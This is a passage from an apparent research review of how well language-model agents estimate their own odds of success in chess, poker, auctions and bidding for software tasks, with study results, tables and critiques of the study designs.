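
That assumes the guesses reflect beliefs about rivals. Zero is also the textbook answer, and the mention of AI opponents may have prompted the models to give it. GPT-4.1 nano usually guessed 0 even against humans. Kim acknowledges that the wording of the prompts may have affected the results, and never asked the models how likely they were to win. The study measures behaviour, from which we can infer how the models rated their rivals, but it provides little evidence that models overestimate their own chances.

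### Confident captures in hidden-piece chess

In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) did ask for probabilities, using a chess variant called Regent Chess. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent, which is the king at the start of the game. From its fourth turn, a player can secretly make another of its pieces the Regent, and it can do so again after 15 more moves. The software logs each change, so Joshi could check afterwards which piece had been the Regent.

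On each turn, the model being tested chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was the Regent. Joshi didn't ask for the chance of winning the game. But capturing the Regent wins immediately, so when a model gives a piece a 70% chance of being the Regent and then captures it, its estimate implies a 70% chance of winning on that move.

Most of the evidence comes from 80 games played by one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It made 62 captures in which it had put its chance of being right at 50% or more. A calibrated player would have been right in at least 31 of them on average, but the model was right in one. Joshi collected the games in two batches, and the model was right in 0 of 22 such captures in the first and 1 of 40 in the second.

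The Brier scores cover all the captures, including the less confident ones. Joshi compared the model with a baseline that gives every remaining enemy piece the same chance of being the Regent. In the first batch the model scored 0.1445, about seven times worse than the baseline's 0.0203. The baseline scored well because captured pieces were rarely the Regent and it never gave any of them a high probability. A miss at 80% confidence scores 0.64, while a miss at 10% scores only 0.01. About 99% of the gap between the model and the baseline in each batch came from the confident captures.

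Joshi also counted confident captures for four other configurations, with much smaller samples.

| Model | Confident captures that took the Regent | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3% to 8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0% to 39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9% to 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer responses allowed | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8% to 68.7% |
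| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5% to 78.5% |

GPT-5 mini and the first Gemini 3 Flash configuration were probably overconfident too, since their whole intervals lie below 50%. The last two rows are compatible with good calibration if the stated chances were close to 50%, and with overconfidence if they were much higher. Joshi warns against reading the table as showing that stronger models are better calibrated. Allowing Gemini 3 Flash longer responses changed its result by about 11 points, almost as much as the 15-point gap between it and GPT-5 mini, a much weaker chess player. Most of the differences between neighbouring rows could easily be due to chance.

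Captured pieces are also an unrepresentative sample, because a piece is often easy to capture when it stands exposed, and exposed pieces were less likely than others to be the Regent. This helps explain why so few captures hit the Regent, but it doesn't justify the model's confidence, because the model could see the board when it gave its probabilities. Joshi also scored the small model's beliefs on every turn after transfers became possible, whether or not it captured anything. Its Brier scores were still worse than the equal-chances baseline, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second.

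The opponent was a fixed program that didn't respond to the model's beliefs, and the timing of its transfers was close to random. Once transfers became possible, none of the predictors Joshi tested, including a purpose-built tracker, reliably did better than assigning equal probabilities. The model therefore couldn't have been expected to find the Regent, but it should have spread its probabilities widely instead of naming a favourite. This resembles the hard-easy effect, so the error might have been smaller against a rival whose transfers followed a discoverable pattern.

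The error may also have little to do with competition. Joshi notes that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last among 15 models in a separate test of stated confidence on ordinary questions, but argues that a generally overconfident model should look bad everywhere, whereas this one's errors were concentrated in confident captures. This argument is weak because the Brier score penalizes confident misses so heavily that any model that is sometimes very confident and usually wrong will show the same concentration.

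Finally, it isn't clear that the model captured pieces because it thought they were the Regent. Of 91 captures where it had named at least two candidates, only 24 were of a piece it had named, about as many as expected by chance. In one game it gave one square a 70% chance of holding the Regent, another 20%, and a third no chance, then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the Regent, so the model won, and someone looking only at the result would have counted this as good play.

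### Judging a poker hand

In poker, an agent's estimate of its equity is closer to an estimate of its own success. A hand's equity is the share of the pot it should win on average, which is the same as its chance of winning if we ignore ties. An agent that says it has 60% equity is estimating a 60% chance of winning the hand if nobody folds.

In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, play 50 tournaments of Texas Hold'em, 1,000 hands in total. Whenever a model mentioned its equity while explaining a move, the researchers compared that figure with one computed by randomly dealing out the remaining cards 1,000 times. Models often used words instead of numbers, so the researchers converted the words by a fixed rule, under which "monster" meant 85%, "strong" 70%, "marginal" 50% and "weak" 30%.

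They then took the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction. A model whose estimates are always 20 points too high gets the same score as one whose estimates are 20 points too high half the time and 20 points too low the other half, so the measure can't show whether estimates tend to be too high. Singla and colleagues also combine the equity error with how well a model names its hand and how often it uses terms such as "range" into a broader prediction score, and they don't list the equity errors separately. We therefore can't tell from the published results whether the models overestimated their hands.

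A player with good judgement can still make wide errors. Suppose its cards have 80% equity against half the hands its rival might hold and 20% against the other half. The correct estimate is 50%. If the computed equity uses the rival's actual cards, that estimate will be off by 30 points every time, although it is neither too high nor too low on average. Converting words to numbers also adds bias, because the same word gets the same number however many players remain. A pair of aces is a "monster" before any shared cards appear, and it wins about 85% of the time against one random hand, but less than half the time against six.

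Someone could answer the question from the same logs by averaging the signed errors in the numerical claims alone. Calls would provide a second test, because a call implies a minimum chance of winning. If a player must pay 50 dollars to call and the pot will then hold 200, calling makes sense at 25% equity or more, and the prompts gave the models this minimum before each decision. Calls that regularly won less than the required share would suggest overestimation more clearly than bets would, since a bet may be a bluff.

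Kimi K2 was right that it had a flush (five cards of one suit) in one poker hand that Singla and colleagues report as a mistake, so the hand isn't an example of overestimation. They say Kimi had only four hearts, but they list five: the jack and queen in its hand and the four, two and six on the table.

Other poker research has found models underestimating their chances. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, describe a hand in which GPT-4o judged a king and a ten to be weak and preferred to fold, although the hand had about 60% equity. All eight models they tested also lost chips in Leduc Hold'em, a small version of poker, to a program that plays close to the equilibrium strategy. These losses alone don't show overestimation, because a player can also lose by underrating its hands or by judging them correctly and then betting badly.

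*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports that models seem to reason about their current hand without considering the whole range of hands that they and their opponents could hold. People similarly tend to judge a contest by their own strengths. Ignoring the opponent's possible hands could lead a player with a decent hand to overestimate its chances when facing a large bet, because the bet suggests that the opponent's hand is better than average. With a bad hand, it could make the player too pessimistic against an opponent who often bluffs.

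In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) directly measured models' beliefs about a rival's hidden cards and other secrets. They tested three small open models in two simplified versions of poker and three other games. For each decision, they compared the probabilities the model stated with what a player should believe if the rival plays the equilibrium strategy. On average, the models would have had to move 25% to 29% of their probability to match the correct belief. A player that ignored all the betting and kept its initial probabilities would have had to move only 17% to 23%, so the models' attempts to learn from their rivals' actions had apparently made their beliefs worse. Like the equity errors in *Poker Arena*, these distances don't show whether the models overestimated or underestimated their rivals.

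### From beliefs to actions

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) suggests that giving agents more accurate beliefs often won't be enough to fix such errors, because an agent may not act on what it believes.

In the simplest game that Sobotka and colleagues tested, a model and its opponent each choose A or B over many rounds, and a table in the prompt gives the payoff for each combination. The opponent follows a fixed strategy, such as playing A 70% of the time, which the model has to infer from past rounds. The researchers estimated the model's belief about this strategy in two ways. They asked the model, and they separately trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to predict the opponent's strategy from the model's internal activity just before it chose a move. The probe's estimates were usually more accurate than the model's own answers.

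Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what the model would have earned by always choosing the best move given the probe's estimate. In about 95% of games, this would have earned more than the model's actual play. Llama 3.1 70B got only 34.4% of the way from random play to the best possible play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. A probe learns from the true answers, so it might extract information that the model never uses, but the models would also have earned more by acting on the beliefs they stated when asked.

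Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. When A was the better move, the models often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was better, they were much less likely to choose the better move. In one example from Sobotka and colleagues, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A only 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. An agent with a strong preference for the letter A would do badly in that game even if it predicted its opponent's move correctly.

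The most direct test of correcting beliefs was to write the probe's estimate into the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably and weakened the preference for A, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs. Kingston and colleagues found a similarly loose connection between beliefs and good choices in their small models. In games where a model's actions responded to the situation at all, Qwen chose a best move for its stated belief 19 percentage points more often than chance, while OLMo did so 4 points less often than chance. They asked for beliefs and actions in separate prompts that described the opponent differently, which may explain some of the mismatch.

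The same problem could arise when agents state their odds of winning, though none of these beliefs were about an agent's own chances. A prompt that brings a debater's estimate down from 75% to 50% may improve its calibration without making it more willing to settle or withdraw. An agent that states inflated odds may also act more cautiously than those odds justify. Researchers have to check an agent's choices as well as its stated odds to find out whether a correction has worked.

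The gap between beliefs and actions seems to be narrowing. Sobotka and colleagues found that it largely disappeared for GPT-5.4 mini when the game had two possible moves, but returned when they added a third.

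## Auctions and the winner's curse

Researchers who study agents in auctions rarely ask them to estimate their chances of winning, and must instead infer what the agents believe from their bids. A bidder can judge its chance of winning correctly and still lose money by winning, so overbidding does not necessarily mean the bidder was overconfident about that chance.

The winner's curse happens in common-value auctions, where the item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much. Each bidder has only an estimate, called its signal. When oil companies bid for the right to drill at a site, for example, each bases its bid on its own survey. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows exactly what the item is worth to it, and that worth differs from bidder to bidder. Kagel and Levin (2001) point out in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* that most real auctions mix the two.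 For example, someone may buy a painting both to enjoy it and to resell it.

When oil companies bid for an offshore lease, the company with the highest estimate of its value tends to win. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is usually too high. The resulting loss is called the winner's curse. In 1971 the petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell argued that this was why oil companies had earned so little from offshore leases.

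### How much the winner overpays

Suppose each signal is equally likely to fall anywhere within 10 dollars of the true value. The n signals divide this 20-dollar range into n + 1 gaps, each 20/(n + 1) dollars long on average. The highest signal lies one gap below the top of the range, so on average it exceeds the true value by 10 − 20/(n + 1) = 10(n − 1)/(n + 1) dollars. This excess is 6 dollars with four bidders and 8 dollars with nine.

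If everyone bids their signal and the winner pays its own bid, the winner loses an average of 6 dollars with four bidders and 8 dollars with nine. To break even, bidders must each bid that much below their signals. In equilibrium they bid about 10 dollars below, because they also want a profit, and the winner earns an average of about 4 dollars with four bidders and 2 dollars with nine.

A bidder that bids its signal and ignores this effect thinks that, if it wins, it is as likely to gain as to lose. With four such bidders, the winner gains only if all four signals are below the true value, which happens in one auction in 16. The bidder may still know perfectly well that it will win a quarter of the auctions. It is wrong about what winning is worth. (A similar selection can occur when agents bid for tasks, where *Agora* (2026) found that overconfident agents can win if nobody calibrates their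 bids.)

### Human bidders

Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, gave signals of this kind to people who had already taken part in at least one similar experiment. According to Kagel and Levin's later survey, winners in groups of three or four earned $4.32 on average, but would have earned $7.48 in equilibrium. In groups of six or seven they lost $0.54 on average, but would have earned $4.82 in equilibrium. People bid higher when they faced more rivals, although they should have bid more cautiously. Beginners did worse, losing $2.57 per auction over their first nine auctions, and 40% of them went bankrupt.

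Bidders can overpay even when their estimates are too low on average. In a classroom experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson, also described in the survey, business students bid on jars of coins and paper clips, each jar worth $8. Their estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. A few very high bids raised that average, but the winners lost money in more than half of the auctions.

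### GPT-4o as a bidder

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the 1986 experiment with language models. Each copy of GPT-4o received a signal, was told to maximise expected profit, and made a single bid. In first-price auctions the winner paid its own bid, and in second-price auctions it paid the second-highest bid.

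| Bidders | Winner's average profit, first-price | Winners who made a profit | Winner's average profit, second-price | Winners who made a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

This looks like the winner's curse seen in people. Losses grow with the number of bidders and are smaller when the winner pays only the runner-up's bid.

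The design makes another explanation likely, though. The item was always worth between 20 and 29 dollars, as the prompt stated, but the signals could be off by up to 20 dollars in either direction. A signal of 35 could therefore come from any value between 15 and 55, which includes the item's whole range. The same is true of every signal from 9 to 40, so these signals contain no information about the value. A careful bidder would ignore them, expect the item to be worth about 24.50, and never bid more than 29 in a first-price auction.

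If the values averaged $24.50, the winning first-price bids averaged about $27 with four bidders and about $30 with six or seven. Winners in the larger groups therefore paid more, on average, than the item's maximum possible value. Ignoring the announced range is a simpler mistake than failing to consider that the winner has probably overestimated the item's value.

The highest signal should average $36.50 with four bidders and $39.50 with seven. If the bidder with the highest signal usually won, GPT-4o bid about $9 below that signal in every group size. On that assumption, the losses grew because the highest signal rose with the number of bidders while the discount stayed the same.

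### Reasoning models

GPT-4o is an old model that answers without extended reasoning. Shah and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model from August 2025. In private-value auctions, its bids deviated from equilibrium by an average of 0.1% in first-price auctions and 0.2% in second-price auctions. In common-value auctions, the deviations were 30.2% and 14.8%, respectively, based on 30 data points each.

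This suggests that reasoning models can calculate a bid correctly and still neglect what they could infer from winning, but the evidence is weak. The deviations don't distinguish overbidding from underbidding, so they don't show that GPT-5 mini bid too high. The benchmark is also doubtful, because Shah and colleagues take their equilibrium formula from the human experiments, and it holds only for signals at least the maximum error away from both ends of the value range. With a maximum error of 20 dollars and a range only 9 dollars wide, no signal qualifies. For three bidders and a signal of 24.50, the formula gives a bid of about 36.50 for an item worth at most 29. A model that bid sensibly could therefore have scored badly.

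Measuring winners' profits would avoid this problem, but Shah and colleagues report them only for GPT-4o. Nobody appears to have published them for the reasoning models of 2026.

### Three reasons for overbidding

The explanation closest to overconfidence is that a bidder thinks its own signal is more accurate than its rivals' signals, which is a form of overplacement. If it learned that it had outbid everyone, it would conclude that the others had underestimated the item. The prompts in the GPT-4o experiment specified the same range of error for everyone's signals, so the bidders had no reason to think their own were more accurate, though they might have thought so anyway.

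A bidder can also overpay without thinking itself better than anyone. In Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's (2005) theory of cursed equilibrium, bidders correctly predict how often their rivals will make each bid, but neglect the connection between those bids and what the rivals know. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) illustrates this with a game about two wallets. Alice and Bob each have between 0 and 100 dollars in their wallets, with all amounts equally likely, and each knows only their own amount. They bid for both wallets together in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the other's bid. Alice has 30 dollars, expects Bob to have 50, and bids 80. If Bob reasons the same way, Alice wins only when he has less than 30 dollars, or 15 on average. On average, the wallets are then worth 45 dollars and Alice pays 65, so she loses 20.

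Eyster and Rabin also allow for partial neglect. A bidder puts weight χ, between 0 and 1, on the mistaken calculation and the remaining weight on the correct one. Alice's bid of 80 corresponds to χ = 1.

Cursed bidders sometimes bid too low, which helps distinguish them from overconfident ones. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) discusses an experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman in which a buyer makes an offer for a company. The company is worth v to its owner and 1.5v to the buyer. Only the owner knows v, and the owner accepts any offer of at least v.

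Suppose v, the company's value to its owner, is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 100 dollars. The best offer is 20 dollars. A cursed buyer expects the company to be worth 82.50 dollars to it (1.5 times the average v of 55) whether or not the owner accepts, so it offers about 46. The companies it buys at that price are worth about 42 dollars to it on average, so it loses about 4 dollars per purchase. If v instead lies between 20 and 40 dollars, the best offer is 40, which every owner accepts. A cursed buyer offers only 32.50 because it overlooks that a higher offer also attracts better companies.

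Holt and Sherman found that people offered too much or too little depending on the range of possible values. Someone who merely overrated their own judgement, or enjoyed winning, would have no reason to offer too little. Testing language model agents on both kinds of range would be useful for the same reason. An agent that overbid where people overbid, and underbid where people underbid, would probably be ignoring what a seller's acceptance implies about the item's value.

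Cohen and Li also cite a 2025 experiment in which people bid against programs that imitated the bidders' own past behaviour. The results were evidence against the idea that cursed bidders hold false beliefs about how their rivals act. Cohen and Li interpret a cursed bidder as someone who understands that rivals with better information bid higher, but forgets to use this when valuing the item.

The remaining explanation is that an agent has all the right beliefs and makes a mistake between them and its bid.

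### Bidding with the odds supplied

Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, isolated such mistakes by telling agents their chances of winning. Each of six small reasoning models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, was given an item's value to it and the estimated chance of winning with each of five or seven possible bids. It had to choose the bid with the highest expected profit, which is the chance of winning times the item's value minus the bid. The researchers based the chances on eBay closing prices in one set of tests and on a simulated advertising market in another.

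Each bidder in this task knew the item's exact value, so none could suffer the winner's curse. The bidders also did not have to estimate their own chances. The models still chose badly when they had to answer after exactly 768 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning. On the eBay tests, their wrong answers cost them 7% to 17% of the profit that a simple calculator would have earned.

Khaleti and colleagues then searched the models' written reasoning for where each choice went wrong. Arithmetic mistakes accounted for at most 5% of the shortfall in five of the six models, and 22% in the sixth, Granite-8B. A more pessimistic way of counting raises these figures to 17% and 45%. The three Qwen models mostly ran out of tokens before finishing the list. When five of the models could stop on their own within 4,096 tokens, they closed 91% to 100% of the gap between their performance without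 reasoning and the calculator's.

Some mistakes came from how the researchers collected the answers. They asked for an answer without first marking the reasoning as finished, and one model, Phi-4-mini, often gave a different answer from the one it had just reached. With the marker added, Phi-4-mini closed 84% of the gap, up from 42%.

But models also passed over the best bid after ranking it first in their own calculations, and when they answered wrongly, they chose the highest bid more often than chance would predict. For DeepSeek-8B and the Qwen models, 40% to 48% of wrong answers on the eBay tests were the highest bid, compared with about 18% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. The options appeared in random order, so their position can't explain this. Khaleti and colleagues suggest that models favor the bid most likely to win, even when it leaves little profit.

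They tested no large models. GPT-5 mini's nearly perfect private-value bids suggest that stronger reasoning models make such mistakes much less often.

### What a high bid implies about the odds

These results make it risky to infer an agent's odds from its bids. Suppose an item is worth 100 dollars to an agent, and the agent is told that a bid of 60 wins half the time and a bid of 80 wins 90% of the time. The expected profits are 20 and 18 dollars, so 60 is the better bid. If the agent bids 80 anyway, an observer who knows that 80 wins 90% of the time would infer that the agent put its chance of winning with 60 below 45%. The agent would seem to underestimate its chances, even though it was told the correct odds.

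Even without mistakes of this kind, overestimating one's chances tends to lower bids in first-price auctions with private values. A bidder that is sure its rivals will bid no more than 10 dollars has no reason to bid 20. Shah and colleagues report that 86% of GPT-4o's bids that clearly missed the equilibrium in these auctions were too high. GPT-4o may have expected strong rivals, been risk-averse, or calculated badly, but the high bids aren't evidence that it overestimated its chances of winning.

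Second-price auctions with private values reveal even less about how an agent judges its odds, because the best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder, whatever the rivals do. People's errors in these auctions are mostly overbids, but 81% of GPT-4o's were underbids. Its average underbidding fell by 47% when the same auction was described to it as one where the price rises and its bid is the price at which it would drop out. The new description changed neither the rivals nor the payoffs, so much of the error probably came from how GPT-4o worked out its bid.

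Overbidding is more informative in common-value auctions. If an agent is trying to make money but regularly loses money when it wins, it has probably overestimated what the item would be worth if it won. That can be an overestimate of success in a different sense, since the agent expects its wins to be profitable more often than they are. Suppose four bidders have independent signals spread evenly within 10 dollars of the true value, and each bids 5 dollars below its signal. A cursed bidder would put its chance of profiting from a win at 75%, but winners would actually profit only 32% of the time.

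To separate these errors, an experiment could ask each agent before it bids how likely it is to win and how likely it is to make a profit if it wins. With four bidders and one item, the answers to the first question should average 25%. Cursed bidders could meet that average and still greatly overestimate their chance of making a profit if they win. Shah and colleagues collected a written plan with every bid but asked for neither probability, so their experiment measures GPT-4o's behaviour but not its estimate of its own chances.

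## Agents that bid for work on their own odds of success

A company with several agents could let them bid for each job. If it pays the winner only when the work succeeds, an agent has to estimate its chance of success to set a sensible price, and an agent that overestimates will ask for too little. Several agents might be able to do the same job, so six can each put their chance at 80% and all be right. The averaging test for debates therefore doesn't apply here, so forecasts have to be compared with results.

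*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) made that comparison for six models on 93 software tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, which collects real problems reported in open-source Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. Before each task, a model read the problem and estimated how many tokens it would use and its chance of solving the problem in one attempt, with no rival involved.

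| Model | Average stated chance | Tasks solved | Tokens predicted | Tokens used | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | −0.111 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | +0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | +0.018 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | −0.111 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | −0.195 |
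| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | −0.305 |

Only Gemini overestimated its chances on average. The three GPT models underestimated theirs by 13 to 17 percentage points. A success rate measured on 93 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points, so the two Claude models may have been well calibrated on average.

These tasks were fairly easy for the models, so we would expect some underestimation from the hard-easy effect. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* found that all three agents tested, including ones built on Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, overestimated their chances on harder coding tasks, where they succeeded only 22% to 35% of the time.

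The models may also have misunderstood what they were forecasting. The success rates came from separate runs in which each model could use a command line, run the tests and revise its work, but the question mentioned only "one attempt". On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 37 (74%) with those tools and 24 (48%) when it could only submit a finished patch without testing it, even with a second try. An average forecast of 63% is too low if the model has the tools and too high if it doesn't.

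The same confusion could help explain why all six models expected to use fewer tokens than they did. A few thousand tokens may be enough to write a patch, but a long session of testing and revision takes many more. The typical forecast was about a fifth of the real figure, according to the appendix to *MarketBench* and to Fradkin and Krishnan's blog post *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*. (The paper's main text gives 2%, which the post gives as the figure for Gemini alone.)

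### The breakeven bid

Suppose an agent receives b dollars if it succeeds, owes a penalty F if it fails, and pays c for tokens either way. If its chance of success is p, its expected profit is pb − (1 − p)F − c. Setting this to zero gives the lowest price at which the agent expects not to lose money:

b = (c + F(1 − p)) / p

Gemini and GPT-5.2 each solved 80.6% of the tasks. With a token cost of $0.10 and a $2 penalty for failure, an agent with that success rate should bid at least $0.61. But Gemini's average forecast of its own success was 92.9%, which implies a minimum bid of $0.26, and GPT-5.2's was 63.2%, which implies $1.32.

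Most of each bid covers the risk of the penalty, so doubling the token cost to $0.20 would raise the correct bid only from $0.61 to $0.73. Errors in the odds therefore matter more here than errors in the token forecasts. Gemini made both errors, and each lowered its bids.

### How an auction selects the overconfident

The six models forecast an average success rate of 72.7% but solved 79.0% of the tasks, so as a group they were underconfident. Yet if all six bid for the same job at similar token costs, the lowest bid would usually come from Gemini, whose forecasts were 12 points too high. An auction can select an overconfident model even when most bidders are underconfident, just as an oil lease auction tends to select the company whose survey most overestimates the oil.

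Fradkin and Krishnan simulated a simpler auction in which each model bid alone against a reserve price, the most that the buyer would pay. The reserve was equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. A model won if it bid below the reserve, and if it then succeeded, it received the reserve rather than its bid. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated the bids from the models' forecasts, using the breakeven formula and the $2 penalty, instead of letting the models choose them.

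Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions, the two Claude models each won 28% to 29%, and GPT-5-mini won 21.6%. GPT-5.2 won 5.4% and GPT-5.2-pro won 5.3%. These rates add up to more than 100% because the models weren't competing with one another.

The gap is so large partly because no bid above $1 could win. With a $2 penalty, even an agent with no token costs would expect to profit from a $1 bid only if it put its chance of success above two thirds. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-pro both had average forecasts just below that, which priced them out of most of the work.

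Underconfident agents therefore miss profitable work. With a true chance of success of 80.6% and a token cost of $0.10, an agent that estimated its chance correctly would earn about 6 cents per auction on average. An agent that put its chance at 92.9% would win nearly twice as often but earn only 1.5 cents, because it would lose money on every extra job, all of them at reserves between $0.26 and $0.61. An agent that put its chance at 63.2% would never win and so earn nothing.

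Gemini also had the largest reported profit, $0.303 per task, compared with $0.080 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.006 for GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 had known perfectly which tasks it could solve, it would have earned $0.385.

However, Gemini's profit is hard to reconcile with the other published figures. If it failed as often on the tasks it won as on all 93, it would have owed the penalty in about 16 of every 100 auctions, an average of $0.33 per auction. Its successes would have earned about $0.39 per auction, leaving $0.06 before token costs. To earn $0.30, it would have had to avoid most of the tasks it was going to fail, and its forecasts were too poor for that. The published profit may leave out some of the penalties, so it is weak evidence that overconfidence was profitable.

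### Fifty live tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan then had all six models bid for the same work. For each of 50 tasks, every model named a price and a chance of success, and the operator computed a score:

p × (value of the task − price) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost

The task went to the model with the highest score. If that model failed, a different model made the second and final attempt. On each attempt, the model submitted a single patch and could not run the tests first.

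The penalty for failure was proportional to 0.5 + p, where p was the model's stated chance of success. The score multiplied this penalty by the stated chance of failure, 1 − p. That product shrinks as p rises above 25%, so a higher p improved a model's score despite the larger penalty. The larger penalty took effect only after the model had won the task and failed.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved out of 50 |
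|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| GPT-5.2-pro assigns each task to a model | 27 |
| Market in which models see their own track records | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24 |

The first market run solved five more tasks than GPT-5.2 alone, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). The market solved eleven tasks that GPT-5.2 failed, and failed six that GPT-5.2 solved. The market also had an advantage unrelated to bidding, since it could give a failed task to a different model.

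The second run of the same arrangement solved six fewer tasks. That is as large as any other gap in the table, so we can't tell from the table which arrangement is best. The blog post says the central planner beat the market, which is true of the second run but not the first. The two runs average 26 tasks, only one fewer than the central router and two fewer than the market with track records.

Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the drop in the second run mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, took tasks from models better suited to them, and then performed poorly. Its overconfidence would have done less damage in the earlier runs with full tools, because there it solved as many tasks as any other model.

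The working environment mattered more than which agent got the job. With a different setup and twice the time limit, GPT-5.2 alone solved 35 of the 50 tasks, but it used 321 million tokens, while the first market run used under 6 million.

### Showing agents their track records

An obvious remedy is to tell each model how it has done before. Fradkin and Krishnan repeated the 93 forecasts with a short card in the prompt showing the model's success rate on the other tasks, its average stated chance of success, and how much it had underestimated its token use. Where possible, they included the model's record on other tasks from the same software project. For one task, the card showed that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 81.5% of 92 other tasks, with an average stated chance of 76.6%, and 85.7% of the 21 from the same project, with an average stated chance of 68.0%.

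With the cards, the agents' average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the true rate of 79.0%, and the mean Brier score improved from 0.1835 to 0.1693. But the results of the simulated auctions hardly changed. Some wins shifted from Gemini to the OpenAI models, and average profit fell slightly, from $0.085 to $0.082 per task.

Brier skill helps explain why. It compares a model's Brier score with the score it would get by stating its true success rate every time. Zero means the model's forecasts are no better than that constant, and a negative number means they are worse. GPT-5.2 scored −0.195, almost entirely because its forecasts were too low on average. Raising all of them by 17 points would have brought its skill to about zero, but a buyer could have done as well as those corrected forecasts by assuming an 80.6% chance of success for every task.

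With the cards, the six models' average skill rose from −0.107 to −0.022. A model that ignored the task and repeated the success rate on its card would also have scored −0.022. This is slightly below zero because the card leaves out the current task, which makes the rate slightly too low when the model succeeds and slightly too high when it fails. The models may well have adjusted the rate for particular tasks, but any such adjustments did not improve their average skill.

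The cards corrected the average, but assigning work well takes discrimination.

Newer models have the same difficulty with visual tasks. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked models to predict their accuracy on 11 kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading charts. Of 26 open models, 23 overestimated their accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash underestimated theirs by 18 and 12 points. When two kinds of task were compared, the open models' predictions identified which one a model was worse at only 52% of the time, while the average accuracy of the other models identified it 94% of the time.

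When given records of past answers, the models mostly repeated how often they had been right. Training them to predict their own accuracy taught them how accurate they were overall, but they still picked the harder of two unfamiliar kinds of task only 48% to 68% of the time. A buyer who knows how models in general perform on a kind of work may therefore learn little by asking the bidders. It did help to let a model try five questions of each kind and record the probability it assigned to its own answers. Those probabilities gave some information about its particular weaknesses, even when the answers were not marked.

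*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found a similar effect of training agents on their own outcomes. The agents' average confidence in individual steps fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, against a true success rate of 5.7%, and much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that base rate. The untrained agent could already rank whole tasks quite well by its chance of success. It succeeded on 56% of the quarter of tasks in which it was most confident, compared with 20% of all tasks. Agents can sometimes tell which tasks they are likely to complete, and this may be easier when most tasks end in failure.

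The live market used a stricter version of the card. Each model had to start from its past success rate minus any past overconfidence, and raise that figure only if the task looked easier than usual. This overcorrects, because the past success rate is a measured result and has no overconfidence to subtract. Based on the figures from the 93 tasks, Gemini would start at about 68%, although it had solved 81%. If the 28 solved tasks were a real improvement, it may have come from lowering Gemini's estimates and not from the models judging their own chances better.

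### Bidding against rivals for a flat fee

The breakeven formula assumes that the agent loses something when it fails. If it doesn't, a low price is weak evidence that the agent is confident. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates a job market in which agents bid against one another over 100 rounds and can skip a round to train. In the main experiments, the winner was paid its asking price however well it did the job, and poor work hurt only its reputation. GPT-OSS-120B took the largest share of the market by asking for 55% of the client's budget on the jobs it won. Its low bids may have reflected confidence that it would do the work well, or they may only have been a way to get the fee.

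Chiu and colleagues also tested a prompt that told agents to assess their own competitiveness, for example by considering whether several lost bids meant they were weaker than their reputation suggested. Agents with this instruction averaged 14.8% of the market, compared with 10.2% without it. Instructions to study rivals and to plan ahead each added about 3 percentage points. But the researchers didn't ask agents for their odds of success, and the skill the agents were assessing was a hidden number in the simulation. The result therefore shows that the prompt improved behaviour, but not whether it improved calibration.

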